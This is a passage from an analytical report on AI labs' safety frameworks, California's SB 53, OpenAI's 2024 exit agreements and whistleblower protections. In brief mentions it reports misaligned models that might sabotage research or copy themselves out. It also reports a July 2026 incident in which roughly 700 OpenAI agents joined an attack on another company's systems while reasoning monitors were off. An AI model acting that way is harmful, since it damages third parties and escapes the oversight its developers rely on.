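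Google's commitment is harder to violate. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated its Deep Think system, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the model that Google said it ran on. Most people would call that increase material, but Google's lawyers could answer that a reasoning test is a poor measure of danger. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the earlier evaluations still applied, and later that Google had done additional ones. Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, and may have picked the cases that look worst.

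### One framework for the law and another for the company

Anthropic and OpenAI each responded to the new laws by writing a second document alongside its existing safety framework. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that in December 2025 Anthropic became the first major technology company to publish a plan for complying with SB 53. Anthropic called this plan the Frontier Compliance Framework and said that the older Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and kept the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

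A company can have innocent reasons to keep its voluntary safety policy separate from the document the law requires. The laws define catastrophic risk by numbers of deaths and dollars of damage, while Anthropic's voluntary policy is mainly about threats to human existence or global stability. A company that put everything into one document would have to revise its safety policy whenever a legislature changed a definition. It might also hesitate to try an ambitious new safeguard if failing to deliver it would be illegal.

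Critics think the companies are moving their stronger promises out of regulators' reach. Gallagher describes Anthropic's compliance framework as significantly thinner than its voluntary policy, because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Not For Private Gain makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, pointing out that the Preparedness Framework requires the company to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level, while the Frontier Governance Framework doesn't. The Preparedness Framework also provides for outside evaluations, but in the Frontier Governance Framework OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from experts.

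The legal document is stronger in some respects, though. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as separate categories of risk, although OpenAI describes much of its approach to both as exploratory. It also has firmer deadlines. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least every 12 months and to publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to a review at least once a year, but when Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026, OpenAI hadn't updated it for 17 months. The company may have reviewed it and decided to change nothing, but outsiders can't tell because the Preparedness Framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce such a decision.

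Each prediction seems right about a different kind of promise. OpenAI's legal document is fairly firm about paperwork that costs little, such as assessments, changelogs and reports, but vaguer about stopping development or bringing in outsiders, which could cost a lot. A lawyer trying to limit the company's liability would probably draft it this way, but so would an executive who wanted to avoid binding commitments.

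A company that misdescribes its voluntary policy can still face a claim for deception. But under SB 53 the attorney general can act against a company for breaking its promise, without having to show that the company misled anyone.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. The earlier policy had committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps that commitment only under certain conditions.

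| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back a model | Anthropic won't train or deploy it without adequate safeguards | Anthropic will delay it if the company has a significant lead, or if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures |
| Competitors' behaviour | Makes no difference | Decides whether Anthropic has to delay |
| Safeguards for future models | Specific lists of required controls | A strong argument that the risk is contained, which is partly a recommendation to the whole industry |
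| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months |
| Safety goals | Part of the commitments | Also a published roadmap of goals that aren't "hard commitments" |

The new conditions matter most in a close race. Suppose Anthropic builds a model that can do the work of a large research team but can't yet show that it is safe, and a competitor with poor safeguards is three months behind. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to wait. Version 3.0 doesn't require it to wait, because its lead isn't secure and its competitor doesn't have strong safety measures. Anthropic would have to publish a report analyzing the risk. If its argument for going ahead relied heavily on the danger from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the report.

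Version 3.0 of the policy also changes the effect of uncertainty. The 2024 version required Anthropic to make a case that a model was well short of dangerous capabilities, so doubt was a reason for more safeguards. The duty to delay in version 3.0 depends on "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors, which Anthropic admits it often won't have. Doubt about a competitor's progress or safeguards may therefore free Anthropic from the duty to delay.

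Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. The company also says that specific lists of controls for future models proved "overly rigid". Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that Anthropic couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Gallagher.

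Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a less flattering reason. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding a dangerous capability could trigger a ruinous delay. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But his argument matters for anyone who wants to make frameworks legally binding, because a strict rule gives a company a motive to misread its own tests, and a large fine would strengthen that motive unless somebody outside the company checks the results.

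Legal exposure appears in none of these explanations. The timing is also evidence against SB 53 as a motive. Anthropic had already moved its legal compliance into a separate document in December, so it had little need to weaken the voluntary policy in February to avoid California's fines. Lawyers may have worried about deception claims. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public later that year, and a promise to pause that executives doubted they could keep might have misled investors. This is speculation, though, and competition is enough to explain the change.

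The one clear trace of legal drafting in version 3.0 is a footnote in which Anthropic says that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with definitions in laws such as SB 53 elsewhere. A lawyer probably wrote or at least reviewed it. The footnote separates version 3.0 from the document that covers those legal definitions, but it doesn't suggest that lawyers wanted to drop the pause.

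Critics have focused on how easily Anthropic could change its promise. In 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", and Gallagher treats version 3.0 as confirmation. GovAI, a research organisation, described its initial reaction as "rather negative" in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but stressed that Anthropic wasn't lowering any existing safeguards. Both views can be right, because Anthropic kept its current safeguards but gave up a promise about future ones.

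SB 53 probably wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment, even if the company had made the voluntary policy its legal framework. The law can stop companies from abandoning commitments quietly, but it would only have required Anthropic to publish the new version with its reasons, which the company did anyway.

Version 3.0 shows the same pattern as OpenAI's legal document, with more reporting and fewer burdensome obligations to act. Since SB 53 doesn't cover the voluntary policy, liability can't be the only cause of it. Companies seem to prefer promising to report over promising to stop, whether or not a regulator can fine them.

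### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first launch the company treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing it without the safeguards the framework requires against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. Such a model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems. If the accusation is right, OpenAI may have broken SB 53 as well as its own rules.

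OpenAI had anticipated the complaint in the system card, the safety report that accompanied the model. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. The wording could be read to mean that any model rated High for cybersecurity needs these safeguards when the company uses it internally. OpenAI said it meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

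Under the broader reading, High cyber capability alone triggers the requirement, and OpenAI probably didn't meet it. The company treated the model as High, and its staff were using it. Its system for monitoring internal use checked activity only afterwards, and OpenAI conceded that this didn't prevent harm in a way that would be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use.

The narrower reading helps OpenAI only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model hadn't shown this ability in proxy tests, and that experts including the Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the result. But OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for the ability. Elsewhere in the card, it reported that the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult cyber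 tasks for tens of hours. However, the model didn't complete any of the realistic multi-stage attacks it was given by the security company Irregular.

The result therefore depends on where the burden of proof lies. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached High for cybersecurity, but treated it as High anyway. The company was less cautious about autonomy, where it took a lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards.

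| How to read the rule | Were the safeguards required? | Did OpenAI comply? |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber capability is enough | Yes | Probably not |
| The model also needs long-range autonomy, and OpenAI needs evidence of it | No, on OpenAI's view of the tests | Yes |
| The model also needs long-range autonomy, and OpenAI must assume it unless tests rule it out | Probably | Probably not |

OpenAI complied with its rule only under the middle reading. That reading may still be right, since the people who wrote a rule may know best what they meant. But several outsiders thought the text was clear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that OpenAI was calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it hadn't followed its plan or updated it in time. Gallagher says that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also concluded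 that the wording was clear.

A court's decision is hard to predict. In contract disputes, judges often interpret unclear wording against the side that drafted it, which here would be OpenAI. But a safety framework isn't a contract, and a judge deciding whether to impose a fine might read unclear wording in the company's favor. SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. That could protect OpenAI's public claim that it complied, but it wouldn't excuse a failure to follow the framework. California's attorney general declined to tell Nolan whether the office was investigating.

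OpenAI could have avoided most of this by changing the sentence before the launch. SB 53 allows a developer to narrow its framework as long as it publishes and explains the change. A careful lawyer comparing the launch plan with the framework should have caught the problem. It isn't public whether any lawyer did this, or whether the legal department suggested the note in the system card. A lawyer very probably read the note before publication, because it admits a flaw in a document that OpenAI's critics consider legally binding.

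The dispute fits the prediction that companies will promise less. OpenAI said it would make the narrower meaning explicit in future versions. Then in May it published its separate legal framework, which mostly covers models released to the public and covers internal use only when the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. A similar complaint about internal safeguards would be harder to bring under that framework. The February dispute may not have caused the change, because Anthropic had split its documents without facing any such accusation and OpenAI also had European rules to satisfy.

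### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware are different because OpenAI couldn't write them alone. In October 2025 the company wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. Both states could have stood in its way, but they let the change go ahead in return for 20 commitments, set out in a memorandum with California and a statement from Delaware. Not For Private Gain describes the restructuring as a loss for the public but says these commitments preserved something important.

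One of the negotiated terms requires OpenAI's directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests. Another lets the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee require safeguards or halt a release. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote for itself, doesn't mention the committee's power to halt a release, so the negotiated text is firmer on this point.

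Some evidence suggests that this power is real. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He said that nobody had pushed back. His testimony doesn't show that the states' agreement caused any of these delays, since the committee existed before the agreement.

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain assessed all 20 commitments using public information.

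| Assessment | Number of commitments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Keeping the headquarters in California |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meeting the attorneys general's staff regularly |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain or too early to judge | 3 | Publishing a yearly report on the mission |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission in safety decisions |

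Most of the commitments marked compliant can be checked against simple facts, but assessing the three marked potentially noncompliant takes judgement. These require directors to consider only the mission, the business to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and most directors to be independent. OpenAI probably meets the last requirement if independence only means not working for the company. Its compliance looks weaker if being a customer also counts against a director's independence, because two new directors run businesses that buy from OpenAI. Even a negotiated promise can therefore be vague if it relies on a word that neither side defined.

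The critics' main evidence on the mission rule is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on another company's systems. In late June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation the agents were running, but advised that stopping it wasn't required. They resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, after patching a server the agents had crashed. OpenAI's monitors of the agents' reasoning weren't running on those evaluations. The incident is strong evidence of poor safety practice, and it involved the kind of internal use at issue in the Codex dispute. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the commitment, because the commitment restricts what directors may consider, and staff can make a bad decision without any director having put profit first.

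In the assessment, "presumed compliant" mostly means that the critics found no sign of a breach. They couldn't see the contract that gives the committee its powers or OpenAI's interpretation of "safety and security", because neither is public. If OpenAI's lawyers read that phrase narrowly, the committee could have a firm right over very few decisions. The attorneys general may know more, because OpenAI's leaders have to meet their staff regularly. The assessment was written by campaigners and lawyers, including Calvin, who have an interest in finding problems, though they credited OpenAI where they found compliance.

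Another commitment requires directors who sit on both the nonprofit's and the company's boards to take yearly training on their duties to each, taught by the company's chief compliance officer and outside counsel. The company's own compliance officer therefore helps explain when directors should put the nonprofit first. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has its own counsel.

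Attorneys general rarely have this much leverage over a developer, so few frameworks will be negotiated in the same way. Gallagher suggests a more general solution modeled on accounting. An independent board, supervised by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules that auditors check American companies against. A similar body for AI could set minimum safeguards that a company couldn't delete when they became expensive. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's flexibility is a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good standards into law. An expert body could respond faster than a legislature, but it would need people who understand the newest models, and many of those people work for the companies it would oversee.

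A smaller reform could borrow from the attorneys general's agreement, which requires the nonprofit to give them 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework first and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. If the law instead required notice before a material change, the attorney general could question the company while its lawyers could still change the draft.

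## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 non-disparagement dispute

Outsiders often rely on former employees to learn whether a frontier developer keeps its safety promises. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. If they refused, they could lose the vested equity they had already earned. The contracts leaked, so anyone can now read them and see which executives signed them.

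Kelsey Piper's (2024) Vox article, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, came out just after the resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI. People wondered why hardly any former employees would talk about the company. Piper reported that criticizing OpenAI would break their exit agreements and could cost them millions of dollars. Five days later, Vox published a second article by Piper with the exit documents themselves.

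### What departing employees had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which work like shares in a holding company. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a contract governing the holding company, gave anyone who left 60 days to sign a general release of claims. If they didn't, the company would cancel all their units, including vested ones, which employees tended to assume were as safe as salary they had already received.

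A release of claims is a promise not to sue over past events. Employers often ask for one, usually in return for severance pay. The holding company's rules for departing members didn't mention criticism, but the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which gave OpenAI room to add other terms.

When someone resigned, OpenAI sent a separation letter that repeated the 60-day condition in a single sentence. The General Release (OpenAI, 2024) was a separate contract of 25 numbered paragraphs. Employees who signed it gave up a long list of claims, including claims for fraud and whistleblower retaliation. They also promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about the company or its officers, employees, shareholders or attorneys in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The promise had no end date and no exception for true criticism.

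The employee also had to keep the terms secret "now and forever", except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. The published wording is slightly narrower, covering only the terms and the amount of any settlement. But a former employee who explained why they couldn't criticise OpenAI would still have broken the agreement by revealing one of its terms.

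In return, the employee kept their vested units and got nothing else. A court might have refused to enforce this agreement, because each side of a contract normally has to give the other something new. OpenAI could have replied that the units had always depended on signing a release, but a lifelong ban on criticism goes well beyond a release of claims, so the employee would have had a decent argument. The employee had little time to find a lawyer, though, because the General Release became void if they didn't sign it within seven days.

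### One researcher's choices

Suppose a safety researcher resigns from OpenAI in early 2024 with vested units worth $4 million on paper. She thinks the company tests its models too hastily and wants to say so publicly. Under her exit agreement, she has these choices.

| What she does | What the papers allowed OpenAI to do |
|---|---|
| Signs and stays quiet | Leave her with the units, subject to its other powers over them |
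| Signs, then criticises OpenAI | Seek damages, an order to stop, the return of her units, and its legal fees |
| Refuses to sign | Cancel all her units after 60 days or, in later papers sent to one employee, exclude her from share sales |

A departing employee with $4 million at stake could lose it by refusing to sign the agreement. Signing and then speaking out would be the riskiest choice, because she could lose the $4 million and also owe damages. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post about the agreements, pointed out that the liability for damages had no upper limit.

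OpenAI would first have had to prove the breach to an arbitrator, and pursuing a former safety researcher would have been terrible publicity. It may never have intended to pursue one, but the researcher couldn't know that when she signed. Even if she thought there was only a 5% chance that OpenAI would take her units, her expected loss from speaking out would be $200,000, before any damages or legal fees.

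The holding company could also act without proving a breach. It could remove a former employee and cancel their units if it decided in good faith that keeping that person as a member would be materially adverse to its interests. It isn't clear whether public criticism would have met that standard, but few people would want to risk their savings to find out. The company could also buy the units at any time for their fair market value, and the former employee would lose any later growth.

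Vox described two employees who asked for more time to review their exit documents. An OpenAI representative told one that they had to sign the release within seven days. Another employee was told that refusing could affect their equity and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

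One employee declined to sign and found a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers with a different threat, that he would be excluded from future share sales if he didn't sign. OpenAI was private, so he couldn't sell his units on a stock exchange. He could sell only in a tender offer, a sale that the company organises or approves, and the holding company's manager could decide who took part. He might therefore have owned units worth millions for years without being able to sell any.

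In October 2025, about 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of equity in one of these sales, an average of $11 million each, according to CzechCrunch's *Včera ajťáci, dnes mají miliony dolarů na účtech*, citing a Wall Street Journal report. When Vox asked about the threat in 2024, OpenAI said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. This answer covered people who had joined a competitor, but didn't directly address people who refused to sign.

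### Who signed the papers

Four OpenAI executives' names appear on the leaked documents.

| Document | Who signed for the company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Separation letter, 2024 | Diane Yoon, vice-president of people, and Jason Kwon, as general counsel of OpenAI GP | Told the employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units |
| General Release, 2024 | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Imposed the ban on criticism and the secrecy |
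| Holding company agreement, April 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive | Let the company cancel units and control share sales |

Altman responded the day after Piper's first article, writing that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that OpenAI had never taken any back. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He added that the company was already changing the language.

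Altman signed the holding company agreement three times, once for its manager, OpenAI GP, and twice as the legal representative of the members, so he was also signing for people whose units the agreement put at risk. Gizmodo wrote that the documents suggested he knew about the cancellation clause. They show that he had the chance to know, but the clause is on page 51 of a dense contract, and chief executives sign many long contracts without reading them closely, often because a lawyer has told them the contract is fine.

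Altman's signatures are better evidence that he knew about the equity provision than that he knew about the ban on criticism. If he had read the clause carefully, he would have learned that OpenAI could cancel the vested units of someone who didn't sign a release of claims, but not that the release also barred criticism. His apology was about the equity provision, so the signatures count against his claim that he didn't know about it. Either he signed without noticing the provision, or he knew about it and later denied it. OpenAI didn't directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses got into the agreement without his knowledge.

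Kwon's signature is harder to explain, because the separation letter is short and states the condition plainly. In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, he said the provision dated from 2019. "The team did catch this ~month ago," he wrote, and he took the blame for not finding it sooner. He became general counsel in 2021, so he probably inherited the provision, but he then had about three years to notice it.

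The letter's description of Kwon is odd too, since by 2024 he no longer ran OpenAI's legal department. He may have kept the title of general counsel at OpenAI GP, or staff may have kept using an old form with his signature on it, in which case he may not have seen each letter.

Kwon's and Altman's accounts can both be true. Staff could have found the provision in April and started to fix it without telling Altman how it had been used. But former employees learned about the fix only after Vox published its story, which reflects less well on OpenAI. If the company had wanted to correct an honest mistake, it could have written to them in April.

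### "Never clawed back"

OpenAI repeatedly said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. When Piper asked whether its promise not to do so was a new policy, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." No evidence has emerged that OpenAI did cancel vested units. The threat may still have had an effect, because the company would not have to carry it out if nearly everyone signed and kept quiet.

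Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign the exit agreement. He said he had to give up what would probably have become a huge sum of money. Futurism noted that the company's denial seemed to contradict him. The most likely explanation is that Kokotajlo believed the terms in the papers and treated the units as lost, while OpenAI hadn't removed them from its records. If so, he still made the sacrifice, even if the company never took anything from him.

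Former employees who had signed couldn't safely explain the agreement in public, so journalists needed either a leak or someone who hadn't signed. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, so he could openly confirm that the choice existed.

### Template, lawyers or executives

The most innocent explanation is that OpenAI copied a standard form and nobody read it carefully. The General Release has flaws that a legal team deliberately trying to trap employees would probably have fixed. It protects "portfolio companies" and "founders", terms that suit a start-up investor better than an AI laboratory. It refers to non-competition obligations set out in the agreement, but the agreement contains none. It mentions limited partnership agreements, although the holding company had by then become a limited liability company. Two of its paragraphs are blank.

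But someone had adapted the form to OpenAI's needs. The release defines "payment" to include equity and lets the company recover equity from anyone who breaks the agreement. Someone also revised the holding company's agreement in April 2023 and either kept the cancellation clause or added it. Copying a form doesn't explain why OpenAI staff refused requests for more time, or why the company replaced one threat with another after an employee found a lawyer.

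Another possibility is that company lawyers designed the exit papers to keep former staff quiet. The way the documents fit together suggests this. Employees accepted units on the condition that they would later sign a release, saw its full terms only when leaving, and then had a week to decide. The threat about share sales is the best evidence of intent, because someone wrote it for a person who had already objected. It also let OpenAI keep saying truthfully that it had never taken back vested equity. A lawyer very probably drafted or checked the threat's wording.

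Still, a lawyer who drafts a threat may be following someone else's instructions. Executives had more to gain from former employees' silence than the legal department did, and Lightcap signed the release that imposed it. No leaked message shows an executive asking for the ban on criticism, and Vox couldn't establish who authorised the threat about share sales. OpenAI's lawyers may also have acted without an explicit order by anticipating what managers wanted, as some of the lawyers Nelson and Nielsen interviewed did.

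These explanations can all be partly right. OpenAI may well have copied a harsh form in 2019, when it was small, and kept it because it was useful. But by the spring of 2024, somebody was using it deliberately. Outsiders would need the drafts and the emails about the employee who resisted to tell whether lawyers or executives were behind this. OpenAI could probably withhold at least some of those documents as privileged.

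The episode counts against the view that lawyers strengthen safety commitments, even if the innocent explanation is true. Reviewing employment contracts is ordinary legal work, and this provision stayed in place for about five years at a company whose mission depended on public trust. Lawyers deserve some credit if they were on the team that caught the problem before Piper's article. Kwon's message, as Vox quoted it, doesn't make clear whether they were.

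### What OpenAI repaired

OpenAI went further within a week of the first article. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May the company told former employees it had not cancelled their vested units and promised not to, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former employees from the bans they had already signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Kwon apologised for the distress the company had caused.

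The exception for mutual agreements is reasonable in principle. If OpenAI and a former executive have promised not to criticise each other, OpenAI can't fairly cancel only its own promise. But senior people are the most likely to negotiate mutual agreements, and they often know the most about how the company made its safety decisions. Bloomberg described the release as covering a majority of past employees, and OpenAI's statement didn't give the number of people excluded.

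The public promises had other gaps. OpenAI didn't commit to letting people who refused to sign take part in share sales, as Piper had said it should. Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* noted that it was unclear whether people who had given up equity by refusing to sign would get it back. The promise never to cancel vested units should have meant they would, but that promise would be worth much less without access to the sales.

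Former employees also remained bound by ordinary confidentiality terms, so a researcher who could now call OpenAI reckless might still be unable to describe the test results behind that judgment. In June 2024, Kokotajlo helped organise an open letter calling on AI companies to let their employees warn regulators and the public about risks. *Platformer*'s "What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?" observed that his only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. The newsletter suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the public accusations contained so little detail.

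A company needs to protect its trade secrets and withhold details of dangerous capabilities that could help criminals. A lawyer can do both with a narrower clause, such as one that lets former staff tell a regulator about a failed safety test but forbids them to publish the model's code. Later disputes have concerned other companies' agreements, including Anthropic's, and whistleblower laws such as California's.

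### The complaint to the SEC

OpenAI's critics also tried to use securities law. On 1 July 2024, a letter to Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, asked the agency to act on a formal complaint by one or more anonymous whistleblowers. The Washington Post (2024) first reported the story on 13 July. In *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), published the same day, the whistleblowers' law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, called the non-disclosure agreements illegal and asked for a federal investigation.

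The complaint relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids companies from impeding people from reporting possible securities law violations to the agency. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements broke this rule by prohibiting employees from communicating with the SEC and making them give up whistleblower awards, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024). The SEC pays these awards to people whose information leads to a large penalty. Aaron Nicodemus, of the trade publication Compliance Week, reported a further allegation that employees had to notify OpenAI when they communicated with regulators.

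The General Release that Vox published supports these allegations only in part. It expressly allowed employees to give information to any state or federal agency and to take part in agency investigations. Whistleblower Network News reported that OpenAI had made no exemption for the SEC in its non-disparagement clauses. The release didn't name the SEC, but its exception for government agencies should have covered it. Employees did have to notify the company if a court or agency ordered them to speak, which is a narrower requirement than reporting every contact with a regulator.

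The allegation about awards is more plausible. One paragraph made employees give up "any monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued claims on their behalf. Another described this as a waiver of further money from OpenAI. The SEC pays whistleblower awards itself, so a careful lawyer could argue that the waiver didn't cover them. But an employee with a week to read the contract might easily conclude that it did, and someone who expects no award has less reason to risk their career. The complaint also covered employment and confidentiality agreements, which may have had stricter terms than the release.

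Even a complete victory for the whistleblowers would have left some safety warnings and public criticism unprotected. Rule 21F-17 protects reports about securities violations, while the Washington Post described the complaint as concerning warnings of grave risks to humanity. The rule may not protect a researcher who tells the SEC that a model can help make a biological weapon, unless OpenAI has also misled its investors about it. It also doesn't protect criticism in a newspaper, and silencing public criticism was the main purpose of the non-disparagement clause.

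OpenAI replied that it wanted to protect its employees' rights and had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process, according to a report on the German technology site heise. This reply addressed the complaint about public criticism better than the one about regulators, because an employee who had signed a confusing waiver would still need someone to tell them that they could go to the SEC and collect an award.

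Five senators wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024 asking about OpenAI's safety efforts, as Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024) reported. Senator Charles Grassley wrote on 1 August that the agreements might be stopping employees from making legally protected disclosures to regulators. A week later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked about OpenAI's protections for whistleblowers, citing a "discrepancy" between Altman's public comments and reports of the company's conduct, according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024).

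The SEC doesn't appear to have announced any penalty or finding against OpenAI over the complaint. It often keeps investigations confidential and doesn't have to explain why it drops one, so its silence doesn't show that the agreements were lawful.

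## Legal treatment of critics since 2024

By 2026 OpenAI's staff could criticise the company quite freely in public. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there, posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. His colleague Mikita Balesni posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. OpenAI fired both men and a third researcher, Jasmine Wang, in October 2026, and thezvi quoted the two posts afterwards. The company accused the three of mishandling sensitive information. The 2024 promises about non-disparagement clauses and equity didn't cover that kind of accusation.

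OpenAI was already firing people over alleged leaks before it changed its exit agreements, so the firings were not a new way of silencing people that replaced the agreements. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* noted that the company had reportedly dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024, a month before Vox published the agreements. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

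### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic, like OpenAI, used non-disparagement terms. In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign such terms and keep them secret. He was relying on private information, but Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, soon confirmed much of the claim on the forum. McCandlish said the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US, but had never tied them to vested equity and was now removing them. He added that anyone who had signed could say so, and that the company wouldn't enforce the terms against people raising safety concerns.

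An important difference is that someone who refused to sign a severance agreement would lose the severance pay, which was new money, while OpenAI had threatened to take equity people had already earned. The secrecy was similar, though, and McCandlish expressed regret that some agreements had been unclear about it.

In October 2024 Anthropic added a promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy that non-disparagement clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clauses existed. The policy still allows clauses against other kinds of criticism, so somebody has to decide whether a complaint about an overworked testing team, for example, is about safety. A signed release from each old agreement would protect former staff better than a policy the company can rewrite.

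### Who can report, and to whom

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. The company's Preparedness Framework lets any employee use that policy to report a suspected breach of the framework. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

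Anthropic's October 2024 policy described a narrower channel, for anonymous reports of possible violations of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior executive who wasn't a lawyer. Anthropic also promised a way to take complaints about that officer to the board.

Lawyers who run these channels represent the company, not the employee, and their involvement may let the company keep the report out of court as privileged.

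California's SB 53 requires large developers to let certain employees report dangers anonymously. The company must update the employee who made the report each month and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The law doesn't specify who runs the reporting channel, so a company can have its legal department run it.

SB 53 also forbids developers to retaliate against these employees or silence them by contract, but it protects only some disclosures. Suppose a safety researcher has good reason to believe that a new model could help someone kill hundreds of people.

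| Whom the researcher tells | Does SB 53 protect the disclosure? |
|---|---|
| A manager, or a colleague on safety work with authority to investigate | Yes |
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Yes |
| An outside evaluator | No |
| A journalist or the public | No |

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They exclude contractors, and probably also a product engineer who finds a danger by accident. Covered employees are protected when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, or a violation of SB 53 by the developer. California's general whistleblower law protects a wider group of employees, but mainly when they report suspected lawbreaking to an agency or within the company.

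Legal protection for employees who raise warnings doesn't ensure that anyone acts on them. According to a letter from members of Congress, described in Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. If the employees had used an anonymous channel under SB 53, the directors should have heard the warning within about three months.

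### Subpoenas to nonprofit critics

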